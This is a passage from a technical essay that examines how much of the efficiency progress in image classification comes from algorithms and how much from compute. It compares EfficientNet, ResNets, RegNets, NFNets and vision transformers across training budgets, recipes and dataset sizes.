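Even that support applies only to the pair of models being compared. ResNet-50 was a fairly small training run for 2015. Epoch AI lists 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP for ResNet-152, a larger version of the network, and 1.0 × 10^20 for Inception v3, which Google published the same month. When the comparison starts at AlexNet, the formula gives algorithms 67% of the credit if it ends at ResNet-50, 52% if it ends at ResNet-152 and 38% if it ends at Inception v3. The time span and the rate of algorithmic progress are nearly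 the same in all three cases, so the high share for the early years partly reflects the choice of a small network to represent 2015.

Vision models weren't unusually short of compute in those years either. According to Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models had similar training budgets until 2020, when the largest language models began to get bigger budgets.

### Whether scarcity encouraged efficient methods

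The decomposition doesn't show why researchers worked on what they did, though a shortage of compute could plausibly lead them to look for ways to save it. The networks behind most of the 44-fold gain were made small to suit the limited computing power of phones, not to save compute in training.

If scarcity encourages efficiency, algorithms should improve faster in fields where compute grows more slowly. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* puts the doubling time of training compute at 6.0 months for vision and 4.8 for language. The estimated time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given level of performance is about nine months in vision and eight in language. This goes slightly against the idea, but both halving times are far too uncertain for a one-month difference to mean much.

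A shortage of compute might even slow algorithmic progress rather than speed it up. In the discussion under *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one reader took the near-equal split to mean that a permanent ban on training runs above the current size would only about double the time to advanced AI, since algorithms would keep improving. Another objected that the decomposition isn't a causal model of research. Finding better algorithms takes a lot of trial and error, and the compute used for that isn't counted in the final run. He gave the example of shortcut connections, which he said researchers had invented long before ResNets but couldn't use without enough compute.

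The first reader replied that such experiments are mostly small, so a ban on the largest runs would not affect them. A third participant thought that large experiments probably matter to some extent, and noted that "small" is relative when the largest runs are growing so quickly. Dividing past gains between algorithms and compute can't resolve this disagreement, which is about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

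Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that compute budgets grew fast enough to reduce the need for compute-saving ideas. They base this on a comparison of compute-saving progress, which gets more accuracy from the same compute, and data-saving progress, which gets more accuracy from the same images. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, compute-saving progress got 59.7% of the total credit and data-saving progress got 5.2%, a ratio of about 11. From AlexNet to ViT-e, the shares were 36.0% and 5.6%, a ratio of between 6 and 7. From ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e, the ratio was 4.

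The underlying rates can't have changed, because the equation fixes both, but the accuracy gained from each year's additions to the compute term C and the data term D does change. Starting from AlexNet, a year's addition to C raises predicted accuracy about 17 times as much as a year's addition to D. For a 2020 model with ViT-H/14's compute and 300 million training images, it raises accuracy only about 2.5 times as much, because compute limits that model less than it limited AlexNet.

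The suggestion is therefore reasonable if it means that a given saving in compute improved accuracy less once budgets were large, which follows from the shape of the fitted equation. But the calculation provides no evidence that researchers came up with fewer compute-saving ideas or had less reason to look for them. The ratios are also uncertain, because the data-saving coefficient of 0.019 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

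### Why the share can't show what happens at larger budgets

The claim that the gains wouldn't carry over to larger budgets is about how old and new methods compare at the same large budget. The equation assumes that the compute-equivalent gain is the same at every budget, so the Shapley calculation does too. The share credited to algorithms, whether 65% or 25%, is therefore not evidence that their advantage is confined to small runs or that it grows with scale.

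If the gain did vary with the budget, it would be less clear what a separate algorithmic share means. Suppose a new design is no better than an old one at a small budget but much better at a large one. The extra improvement then requires both the new design and the extra compute. With two inputs, the Shapley method gives half of that joint gain to each. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but it is little help in predicting what the new design would contribute at an even larger budget.

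## Efficient small networks when the budget grows

Small networks built to run on phones account for most of the 44-fold fall in training compute. Researchers have since trained larger versions of these designs alongside ordinary convolutional networks. EfficientNet still needs fewer operations than the ordinary networks at the larger sizes, but the difference is smaller.

### How the small networks save operations

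If an ordinary convolutional layer has filters k pixels wide and turns M input channels into N output channels on a grid of D × D positions, the number of multiply-adds is

k² × M × N × D²

Howard and colleagues built MobileNet by splitting this work between two layers. A depthwise convolution applies one filter to each channel separately. A pointwise convolution, whose filters are one pixel wide, then mixes the channels. Together they take

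k² × M × D² + M × N × D²

A typical MobileNet layer has filters 3 pixels wide, 512 channels in and out, and a 14 × 14 grid:

| Layer | Calculation | Multiply-adds (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 9 × 512 × 512 × 196 | 462 |
| Depthwise convolution | 9 × 512 × 196 | 0.9 |
| Pointwise convolution | 512 × 512 × 196 | 51.4 |

The pair takes 52.3 million multiply-adds, 8.8 times fewer than the ordinary layer. Dividing the second formula by the first gives 1/N + 1/k², so the saving approaches ninefold as the layer gets wider. The arithmetic saving therefore doesn't shrink in bigger networks, but the loss of accuracy might change with size.

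Howard and colleagues trained MobileNet with ordinary convolutions and with depthwise ones. The ordinary version used 4,866 million multiply-adds per image and reached 71.7% top-1 accuracy. The depthwise version used 569 million, an 8.6-fold reduction, and reached 70.6%. Widening MobileNet from three quarters to full width adds 2.2 points for 1.75 times the operations. At that rate, making up the missing 1.1 points would take about a third more operations, so the reduction in operations at equal accuracy is closer to 6.5-fold.

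A grouped convolution divides a layer's channels into g groups, which cuts the layer's operations by a factor of g. A depthwise convolution is the extreme case, with one channel per group. Pointwise layers account for 95% of MobileNet's operations, which is why *ShuffleNet* uses groups in those layers too.

EfficientNet combines depthwise convolutions with a rule for enlarging the network. Each step multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and image resolution by 1.15, which roughly doubles the operations per image. Tan and Le enlarged EfficientNet-B0 this way to 1.8 billion operations per image and got 81.1% accuracy, against about 79% when they increased only one of the three.

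Tan and Le found the three multipliers by a small search around B0, then extrapolated them to every size up to B7, which needs about 95 times as many operations per image. They acknowledged that searching around a large network might give better multipliers, but that search would have needed far too much compute.

### EfficientNet against ordinary networks

EfficientNet and ResNet-50 had different training recipes in their published results, so a fair test of the designs needs a common recipe.

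Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, trained hundreds of randomly chosen small networks for 10 epochs each and looked for what the best had in common. This led to a family of simple networks called RegNet, which use grouped convolutions. They then trained the best RegNets and the EfficientNets for 100 epochs each, without the extra techniques in EfficientNet's own recipe:

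| EfficientNet | Operations (billions) | Top-1 error | RegNetY operations (billions) | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 0.4 | 24.9% | 0.4 | 25.9% |
| B2 | 1.0 | 23.4% | 0.8 | 23.7% |
| B3 | 1.8 | 22.5% | 1.6 | 22.0% |
| B4 | 4.2 | 21.2% | 4.0 | 20.6% |
| B5 | 9.9 | 21.5% | 8.0 | 20.1% |

EfficientNet is ahead up to about 1 billion operations and behind from 1.8 billion. The plain recipe evidently holds back the largest EfficientNets, so the budget alone may not explain why the gain appears to shrink and then reverse. B5 does slightly worse than the smaller B4 under the plain recipe, but better under its designers' recipe, with an error of 16.7%.

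A different recipe reverses the result at B4's size. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained many designs with recipes tuned for ResNet-50. With 300 epochs, B4 reached 82.4% and the RegNetY with about the same operation count reached 81.3%. With 600 epochs, they nearly tied at 81.6% and 81.5%. Chance explains little of the 1.1-point gap at 300 epochs, since accuracy across 100 runs of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Wightman and colleagues warn that even a shared recipe can favour one design. In their tests, ResNet-50 beat a vision transformer of similar size under the recipe tuned for ResNet-50 but lost under the one tuned for the transformer.

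Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) ran the more informative comparison in *Revisiting ResNets*. They trained ResNets for 350 epochs with a recipe close to EfficientNet's and made two small architectural changes that were already in common use. They called the resulting networks ResNet-RS. The table's operations column shows how many times more operations the ResNet needs, and its time column shows how many times longer EfficientNet takes per training step on Google's TPU chips.

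| EfficientNet | Top-1 accuracy | ResNet-RS accuracy | ResNet's extra operations | EfficientNet's extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | 80.1% | 80.3% | 4.2× | 1.8× |
| B4 | 82.9% | 82.8% | 2.9× | 2.2× |
| B5 | 83.7% | 83.8% | 2.7× | 1.9× |
| B6 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 1.8× | 2.7× |

EfficientNet's advantage in operations falls as the networks grow, though by less than the last row shows. Bello and colleagues note that B6 would probably gain 0.1 to 0.3 points from the newer method of distorting images that they used for B5. If it gained 0.2 points, its nearest match would be a ResNet that needs 2.8 times as many operations. No ResNet-RS they trained reached B7's 84.7%, and the closest, at 84.4%, needed 1.7 times as many operations as B7.

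EfficientNet's lead over ResNets seems to shrink from about fourfold to between twofold and threefold. Results from Wightman and colleagues are consistent with this. B2 matches ResNet-50 at 80.4% with 4.1 times fewer operations, and B4 matches a more heavily regularised ResNet-152 at 82.4% with 2.8 times fewer. The decline continues the one in Hernandez and Brown's data, where EfficientNet's gain over a ResNet was about 9-fold at AlexNet's accuracy and 7-fold at ResNet-50's. The recipes and the ResNets differ too much to treat all these points as a single trend.

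These are still modest budgets. The ResNet that matches B6 took about 9 × 10^19 FLOP to train, some 175 times AlexNet's total.

### Why the lead shrinks

Depthwise convolutions don't seem to be the cause. Tan and Le (2021), in *EfficientNetV2*, replaced them with ordinary convolutions in more and more of EfficientNet-B4's layers:

| Ordinary convolutions in | Operations (billions) | Top-1 accuracy | Training images per second on a V100 |
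|---|---|---|---|
| No blocks | 4.5 | 82.8% | 155 |
| Early blocks | 7.5 | 83.1% | 216 |
| Early and middle blocks | 21.3 | 83.1% | 223 |
| All blocks | 34.4 | 81.7% | 206 |

Replacing the depthwise convolutions in B4 with ordinary ones multiplies the number of operations by 7.6 and lowers accuracy by 1.1 points. In MobileNet, which is about an eighth of the size, the same change multiplied operations by 8.6 and raised accuracy by 1.1 points. Over this range, the saving from depthwise convolutions looks nearly independent of network size, and it may even grow with size. B4 probably loses accuracy because of overfitting, since the change raises its number of parameters from 19 million to 132 million. Ordinary convolutions might do better with many more training images, but neither experiment tested that.

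EfficientNet's scaling rule is a likelier cause. It makes B7's images 600 pixels wide, although Bello and colleagues found diminishing returns above 320 pixels. When they trained EfficientNets on smaller images without changing the networks' depth or width, the networks reached a given accuracy in less time.

When scaled up, EfficientNetV2 uses a smaller maximum image size than the original EfficientNet and adds layers mainly to the later stages. At 79.8% accuracy it needs 1.2 billion operations per image, against 1.0 billion for the original. Near 83.7% it needs 8.8 billion against 9.9 billion, and near 85% it needs 24 billion against 38 billion. The ratio of the original's operations to EfficientNetV2's therefore rises from about 0.8 to 1.6 as the networks grow. EfficientNetV2's layers were also chosen by a new search, so the scaling rule may not explain all of the improvement. But the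 result shows that the original family's weakness at large sizes was at least partly fixable.

Whether to deepen or widen a network also depends on how long it trains. Bello and colleagues found that widening ResNets worked best with 10 epochs and deepening them with 350, while results at 100 were mixed. Radosavovic and colleagues, who trained for 25 epochs, found that the best depth stayed at about 20 blocks regardless of the operation count. A rule fitted to short runs can therefore fail on long ones, even if the network stays the same size.

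Radosavovic and colleagues also tested some of EfficientNet's minor components in networks of 0.4 billion and 6.4 billion operations. Swish, the function that EfficientNet applies to each layer's output, did better than the simpler ReLU at the smaller size and worse at the larger. But Swish did much better than ReLU when they restricted the networks to depthwise convolutions, which EfficientNet uses, so the reversal may not apply to EfficientNet. The inverted bottleneck, a block that widens the channels internally and then narrows them again, did slightly worse than a plain block at the smaller size and worse still at the larger.

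Grouped convolutions remained useful in large RegNets, though the best number of channels per group rose with the operation count. The layers also got wider, so the larger groups don't necessarily mean that large networks need a greater share of the possible connections between channels.

### Fewer operations but longer training

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Depthwise convolutions do little arithmetic on each number fetched, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Large images make this worse by filling memory. EfficientNet-B6 uses 1.8 times fewer operations than its matching ResNet-RS, yet each training step takes 2.7 times as long on TPUs and 3.3 times as long on V100 graphics cards.

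The same effect explains the speeds in the B4 experiment, where ordinary convolutions in the early blocks increased the number of operations by two thirds but made training 39% faster. EfficientNetV2 also uses ordinary convolutions in its early blocks. Tan and Le trained it and B7 with the same improved method. EfficientNetV2 reached 85.1% accuracy in 13 hours, and B7 reached 85.0% in 54 hours. B7 took about four times as long to train, although it used only 1.6 times as many operations.

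EfficientNet trains slowly even at small budgets. In the RegNet comparison, B0 took 11.7 hours to train, while a RegNetY with the same operation count took 5.1. At this size, EfficientNet was still more accurate for the same number of operations, but its lead would seem to vanish if the two were compared by training time. The 44-fold figure is based on operation counts, so longer running times don't contradict it, but they do mean that the saving in chip time or money was probably smaller.

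In *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026) measured the electricity used in small training runs. They trained seven networks for 40 epochs on 10,000 ImageNet images, 10 per category, using two older P100 graphics cards. By the usual formula, EfficientNet-B0's run took about 9 × 10^14 FLOP, a thirteenth of what it needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy in Hernandez and Brown's measurement.

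| Network | Operations per image (billions) | Energy (kWh) | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 0.1 | 0.14 | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 97.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 8.9 | 2.58 | 96.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 8.7 | 0.83 | 41.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.7 | 3.03 | 29.7% |

EfficientNet-B0 had the highest accuracy and the two vision transformers the lowest. Cortes and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the transformers' need for more images. But the accuracies can't come from ordinary training from scratch, because B0 reached 97.2%, well above the 93.3% its designers got from the full 1.28 million images. The convolutional networks may have started from parameters already trained on ImageNet. If so, the ranking is weak evidence of how well the networks learn from 10 images per category.

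The energy readings are more useful, although each network was run only once. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with large depthwise filters, used 3.1 times as much energy as ViT-B/32, even though the two use almost the same number of operations. Cortes and colleagues attribute the difference to memory access, and expect it to be smaller on newer graphics cards with faster memory.

### Training recipes that help large networks more

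Bello and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 200-layer ResNet from 79.0% to 83.4%, and three quarters of the improvement came from training changes alone. The new recipe ran for 350 epochs instead of 90, so it used almost four times the compute. Without the new regularisation, which counters overfitting, the extra epochs lowered accuracy by half a point.

Wightman and colleagues' shortest recipe separates better training from more training. It lasts 100 epochs but uses images 160 pixels wide instead of 224, so it takes about 43% less compute than the standard 90 epochs. It also mixes pairs of images together and distorts them more strongly. They applied it to ResNets of five sizes:

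| Network | Standard recipe | Short 2021 recipe | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.2% | −1.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 73.0% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 78.1% | +2.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 79.8% | +2.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 80.6% | +2.3 |

ResNet-34 reaches nearly the same accuracy with both recipes, so the newer one gives an efficiency gain of just under 1.8-fold. The gain is larger at higher accuracy, where ResNet-50 with the new recipe almost matches ResNet-152 with the old one using a fifth of the compute. The old recipe's budget only triples between these two comparisons. Part of the jump comes from the different building block that ResNets use from 50 layers up, but the recipe's benefit does increase with size.

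That increase probably depends on the fixed dataset. Large networks can memorise 1.28 million images, and distorting the images makes memorising them harder. Howard and colleagues used less distortion for MobileNet because small networks overfit less. Bello and colleagues point out that researchers omit many of these techniques when pre-training on around 300 million images. The gain from better recipes may therefore grow with the budget on ImageNet-1k but shrink once images are plentiful.

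### Batch normalisation and its replacement

Ioffe and Szegedy reported a 14-fold cut in training steps at 72.2% top-1 accuracy from batch normalisation combined with a higher learning rate and other changes. In 2021 Brock and colleagues built a family of accurate networks, the NFNets, without it. They standardise the filters' parameters instead of the layers' inputs, and limit each update in proportion to the size of the parameters it changes. Tan and Le list their results next to networks that do use batch normalisation, with training times converted to the same 32 TPU cores:

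| Network | Batch normalisation | Top-1 accuracy | Operations (billions) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | yes | 84.7% | 38 | 139 |
| NFNet-F1 | no | 84.7% | 36 | 20 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | yes | 85.7% | 53 | 24 |
| NFNet-F3 | no | 85.7% | 115 | 65 |

NFNet-F1 matches the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 with about the same number of operations and a seventh of the training time. EfficientNetV2-L matches the accuracy of NFNet-F3 with less than half the operations. Neither comparison isolates the effect of batch normalisation, because the networks differ in many other ways, but the NFNet results show that a network can reach high accuracy without it. Google researchers later pre-trained NFNets on billions of images.

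Ioffe and Szegedy measured the 14-fold gain from batch normalisation against a network with nothing in its place, whereas the NFNets have a substitute, so the NFNets don't show that the gain has shrunk. Testing that would require training a large network without batch normalisation or a substitute. Hernandez and Brown tried this with a small ShuffleNet, which failed to learn at all. If large networks fail in the same way, the gain over having nothing is undefined, and certainly not small. It seems more likely that the substitute replaced batch normalisation's gain than that the gain shrank.

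A replacement for batch normalisation that works equally well preserves the saving over the methods of 2012, so the 44-fold total doesn't depend on batch normalisation staying in use. But the two savings don't multiply, so adding batch normalisation to an NFNet wouldn't make it another 14 times more efficient.

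## Vision transformers and convolutional networks at large pre-training budgets

EfficientNet's lead over ordinary convolutional networks shrank as both grew, but the largest budgets in that comparison were only about 10^20 FLOP. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) compared ResNets with vision transformers at budgets from 5 × 10^19 to 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 100 to 9,000 times AlexNet's training budget.

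The newer design was the vision transformer (ViT), which uses attention to relate patches of an image, often 16 pixels wide. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the image. A ViT has to learn almost all of this from its training images.

### ResNets and transformers on the same images

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained seven ResNets, six ViTs and five hybrids of the two on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 303 million labelled images. They trained each network for 7 or 14 epochs with the same optimiser, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1k and several smaller datasets. The ViTs needed 2 to 4 times less compute than the ResNets to reach the same average accuracy over five datasets.

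On ImageNet alone, the gain is closer to twofold. ViT-B/32, a medium-sized network with patches 32 pixels wide, reached 80.7% top-1 accuracy with 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP. A 101-layer ResNet needed 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP for the same accuracy, or 1.7 times as much. Near the top of the range, ViT-L/16 reached 87.1% with 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the largest ResNet reached 87.2% with 3.3 × 10^21, or 2.1 times as much. The gain changed little between these two comparisons, although the ResNet's budget grew 34-fold.

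The appendix to the paper lists every network's budget and accuracy, which makes a fuller check possible. The table below interpolates between the ViTs' budgets to estimate how much compute a ViT would need to match each ResNet. ("152x2" means 152 layers at twice the standard width.)

| ResNet | Budget (10^18 FLOP) | ViT's gain, ImageNet | ViT's gain, ImageNet with cleaned-up labels | ViT's gain, average of five datasets |
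|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152x1 | 141 | 1.7 | 0.9 | at least 2.6 |
| 152x2, 7 epochs | 563 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 152x2, 14 epochs | 1,126 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 200x3 | 3,306 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

The result depends on which of the three measures is used. The ImageNet column shows no trend. The five-dataset average seems to rise with the budget, even without the 5.9, which mostly reflects the ResNet's poor use of compute (doubling its epochs added only 0.2 points to its average). But accuracy on some of the five datasets is already close to 100%. On Oxford Flowers, the smallest ViT scores 99.3% and the largest ResNet 99.0%, so no ResNet budget in the experiment was enough to match it. The rise may therefore have more to do with how well the networks adapt to small datasets than with ImageNet.

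The ViTs' lead mostly disappears in the middle column, which uses ReaL, a corrected set of labels for the same ImageNet test photographs. ResNet-152x2 scored 89.7% with 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, while ViT-L/16 scored 89.4% with 7.8 × 10^20. This may be because ViTs are better at learning the quirks of ImageNet's original labels. It may also be noise, because ReaL accuracies are so close together that the largest ViT beat the next largest by less than 0.4 points with 2.7 times the compute.

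The ViTs' savings in operations, unlike EfficientNet's, should carry over to training time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues timed the networks on Google's TPU chips and found that ViTs ran about as fast as similar ResNets.

### Hybrids and their vanishing lead

In the hybrids, a ResNet-50 processes the image, and a transformer takes its output as a grid of patches. The hybrids outperformed pure transformers at small budgets. The next table gives their gain over pure ViTs on ImageNet, again by interpolation. It omits one hybrid that was less accurate than another trained with less compute.

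| Hybrid's budget (10^18 FLOP) | Top-1 accuracy | ViT's budget for the same accuracy (10^18 FLOP) | Hybrid's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 84.9% | 287 | 2.7 |
| 246 | 85.7% | 502 | 2.0 |
| 859 | 86.6% | 1,009 | 1.2 |
| 1,668 | 87.1% | 1,567 | 0.9 |

This is one of the clearest cases of a shrinking gain in image classification, because the networks share their training images and nearly all their settings, and the lead of the transformers with convolutional layers falls at every step. Dosovitskiy and colleagues were somewhat surprised, since they had expected convolutional processing to help a transformer of any size. A plausible reason is that the convolutional layers supply knowledge about images that a large transformer learns anyway.

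The smallest hybrid needed about a fifth of the compute of a ResNet with the same accuracy, while the largest needed a little over half. If we count the hybrids among the new methods, the best new design's efficiency gain over ResNets on ImageNet falls from a factor of about 5 to about 2 within this range.

That result covers only one way of combining the two designs. CoAtNet, a later Google model, mixes convolutional and attention layers within one network, and its lead might not fade in the same way.

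### Too few images, not too little compute

The ViTs did badly when they had only ImageNet-1k to learn from. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report accuracies a few points below those of ResNets of similar size. The larger ViT was also worse than the smaller one until both had far more images:

| Pre-training images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (1.3 million) | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k (14 million) | 84.0% | 85.2% |
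| JFT-300M (303 million) | 84.2% | 87.1% |

The runs on larger datasets generally used more compute, but it was too few images that limited ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-1k. It went through the dataset 300 times, using about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The smaller ViT-B/32 used less than half as much compute on JFT-300M and scored four points higher.

In a second experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained networks on 9, 30, 90 and 303 million images from JFT-300M, using the same settings for each, and tested them with a few labelled examples per category. ViT-B/32 did much worse than ResNet-50 when trained on 9 million images and better when trained on 90 million or more, and it takes slightly less time per image. ViT-L/16 likewise went from worse than ResNet-152x2 to better as the number of images grew.

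The ViT's advantage over a ResNet depends strongly on the number of training images. Once images are plentiful, its advantage on ImageNet barely depends on compute. The training recipe also explains part of the ViT's deficit on ImageNet-1k, since Wightman and colleagues' transformer-tuned recipe put a ViT ahead of ResNet-50 there.

### Improvements that suit bigger machines

A single rate of progress is harder to define when a method, like the ViT, is worse than its predecessor in one setting and better in another. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, distinguishes software changes that improve a program on any computer from those that adapt it to newer, bigger computers and may not help on an old one.

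He proposed two matches between an old and a new chess program to tell them apart:

1. Give the old program the computer it was written for, and find how little compute the new one needs to beat it.
2. Give the new program its own, much bigger computer, and find how much compute the old one needs to compete.

The first match measures improvement at the task the old program was designed for, and the second also includes adaptation to bigger machines. In Christiano's made-up example, the new program needs 100 times less compute in the first match, but the old program needs 10,000 times more in the second. He notes that the first match understates progress if people have stopped working on small computers, and that the modern program in that match should be whichever one runs best on small computers.

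The 44-fold figure is a result of the first kind because it starts from AlexNet's own training budget. Nobody has run the second kind of comparison for AlexNet, which might not be competitive on ImageNet-1k at any budget.

An experiment by the machine-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy shows how a vision model can be adapted to bigger machines. In 2022 he rebuilt a 1989 convolutional network that read handwritten digits. It had 9,760 parameters and trained on 7,291 tiny images, which took about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, roughly eight million times less than AlexNet. His copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits. A modern error measure and optimiser reduced this to 72 with the same number of epochs. Shifting the training images slightly, adding dropout and using a simpler function for each layer's output then cut the errors to 32.

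Only the first step in these gains needed no extra compute, although Erdil and Besiroglu describe all of them that way. To get from 72 errors to 32, Karpathy raised the number of epochs from 23 to 80, which took about 3.5 times the compute. Extra epochs had done little for the original recipe, but the newer techniques made them useful, which is a different benefit from saving compute.

Karpathy also tried a miniature ViT with about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, but it couldn't match the convolutional one. He thought that residual connections and batch normalisation, too, matter mainly in much larger networks. Hernandez and Brown credit both techniques with part of the 44-fold efficiency gain. If Karpathy is right, these techniques made almost no difference at the scale of the 1989 network but a substantial one at the scale of AlexNet.

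In a similar case from chess, a commenter on Christiano's post who had tested several programs reported that Leela, which uses a neural network, did worse than traditional programs with little compute but gained slightly more from extra compute.

Rough comparisons with ResNets exist at both ResNet-50's original training budget and the larger budgets of 2020. EfficientNet-b1 needed about 7 times less compute than ResNet-50 to reach the same accuracy. On JFT-300M, at 2020 budgets, ViTs needed 2 to 4 times less compute than ResNets. If much of the progress since 2015 came from adapting to bigger machines, the savings should be clearly larger at the 2020 budgets, but they are smaller. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because EfficientNet-b1 also had a newer training recipe than ResNet-50, while the ResNets and ViTs on JFT-300M shared one.

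### What a stronger baseline does to the gain

Dosovitskiy and colleagues' best-known comparison makes the ViT look far more efficient than their controlled study does. ViT-L/16 reached 87.8% on ImageNet after 680 TPU-core-days of pre-training. BiT-L, an earlier Google ResNet pre-trained on the same images, reached 87.5% after 9,900, almost 15 times as many. Dosovitskiy and colleagues caution that the training schedule, optimiser and other settings may also affect such a comparison.

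The length of the training schedule probably matters a good deal. The BiT researchers trained ResNets for about 30 epochs, compared with 7 or 14 in the controlled study. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues doubled the epochs for ResNet-152x2, its ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, so long schedules seem to use a lot of compute for a small improvement in a ResNet. Most of the 15-fold gain disappears when both architectures are trained with the same recipe.

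If someone finds a way to run the old method with k times less compute, every gain measured against it shrinks by a factor of k. A poorly tuned baseline can also distort how the gain changes with the budget. Researchers tune old networks mostly at small sizes, where experiments take less compute. If the old network is badly tuned only at large sizes, the new one's gain will appear to grow with the budget.

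Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, argue that this happened to convolutional networks. Many researchers believed that ViTs scale better, but they had usually compared them with the original ResNets. Smith and colleagues instead used NFNets, the convolutional networks without batch normalisation. They pre-trained a range of sizes on JFT-4B, a larger collection of about 4 billion images, with budgets from 400 to 110,000 TPU-v4 core hours. The table compares their largest network with published ViTs:

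| Network | Type | Top-1 accuracy | TPU-v4 core hours | TPU-v3 core hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 | 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 | over 500,000 |

(For NFNet-F7+ on the older chip, the paper prints 250 hours, evidently missing a "k".)

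These runs are larger than any in the 2020 study. Training ViT-g/14 with the settings Zhai and colleagues published, a million steps of 16,384 images each, takes about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the budget of the largest ViT from 2020. At this scale, ViTs are about as compute-efficient as a good convolutional network (a gain of about 1×).

This weakens the case that attention was the reason for the progress since ResNets. The progress itself remains, because if ViTs were still 2 to 4 times as efficient as ResNets at these budgets, NFNets would be too. Convolutional networks also benefited a lot from large-scale pre-training, since the best NFNet trained only on ImageNet had reached just 86.8%.

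The match is only approximate. Smith and colleagues estimated the NFNets' compute by eye, from the typical number of training steps per second. They had optimised the NFNets for the TPU-v4, on which NFNet-F7+ takes 8 to 15% less time than the two ViTs of similar accuracy. On the TPU-v3 it takes 9 to 19% more. Both comparisons use chip time, so counting operations could give a different ratio. The ViTs also trained on an earlier version of the dataset, with 3 billion images.

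Near 90% accuracy, small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in compute. ViT-G/14 beats ViT-g/14 by 0.25 points with 2.3 times the compute. At that rate, a tenth of a point takes about 40% more pre-training compute. Smith and colleagues gained that much, reaching 90.4%, by showing the network several distorted copies of each image during fine-tuning. A comparison near 90% therefore can't distinguish a 1.4-fold efficiency gain from no efficiency gain, but it makes a large advantage for ViTs unlikely.

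### How steeply the error falls

Dosovitskiy and colleagues don't report scaling exponents, which would show whether the gain changes with the budget, but simple power-law fits to their ImageNet results give rough values. The values in the second column come from fits made after subtracting an error floor of 8%. That floor is a guess, set a little below the 9.55% error of ViT-G/14, the most accurate network in the table above.

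| Networks | Exponent with no floor | Exponent with an 8% floor |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ResNets | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Six ViTs | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Five hybrids | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The choice of floor roughly doubles every exponent, so the values mean little, but comparisons between them depend less on the floor. ResNets and ViTs improve at nearly the same rate, with ResNets slightly faster. Hybrids improve more slowly, as expected from their vanishing lead. Each slope is fitted to only five to seven networks, with no search for the best network at each budget, so small differences between slopes could easily be due to chance.

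Zhai and colleagues did look for the best ViT at each budget. They fitted this curve to the error E at compute C:

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

Here b is the exponent and c is the error floor. The constant d flattens the curve at very small budgets, where even a poor model gets some images right by guessing. They had no matching curve for ResNets, and warn that their conclusions may not apply to other kinds of network. Smith and colleagues found a straight line on logarithmic axes for NFNets, but they plotted loss on held-out JFT-4B images rather than ImageNet error, so the line's slope isn't comparable with b.

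The exponent can be hard to determine even with one network and one test. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, tracked a ViT-B/16's error on ImageNet as it was pre-trained on more images. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the error over the first 500 million images almost equally well. The 0.24 curve fitted best, but the 0.40 curve best predicted the error after one to two billion images. They recommend judging such curves by how well they predict larger runs.

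An error of that size would seriously distort a comparison of two methods. If both have a true exponent of 0.40 but a researcher estimates 0.24 for the old one, the compute-equivalent gain calculated from the formula would appear to grow 16-fold over a thousandfold increase in the budget, when in fact it stays the same.

Much of the evidence that better methods do not change the exponent is about the exponent for data, not compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Hestness and others, which found the same data exponent for two kinds of recurrent network and for two optimisers. A 2022 study found little difference between several transformer designs. On this view, a better method lowers the whole error curve without making it steeper. Some theories also predict this, including one described by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues in which the exponent depends on how many independent ways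 the data can vary, and not on the network.

In vision, error can fall at different rates for different architectures as images are added. ViTs did worse than ResNets with 9 million images and better with 90 million, so their error curves cross, which curves with the same slope can't do. The ViT's error falls more steeply, at least over that range.

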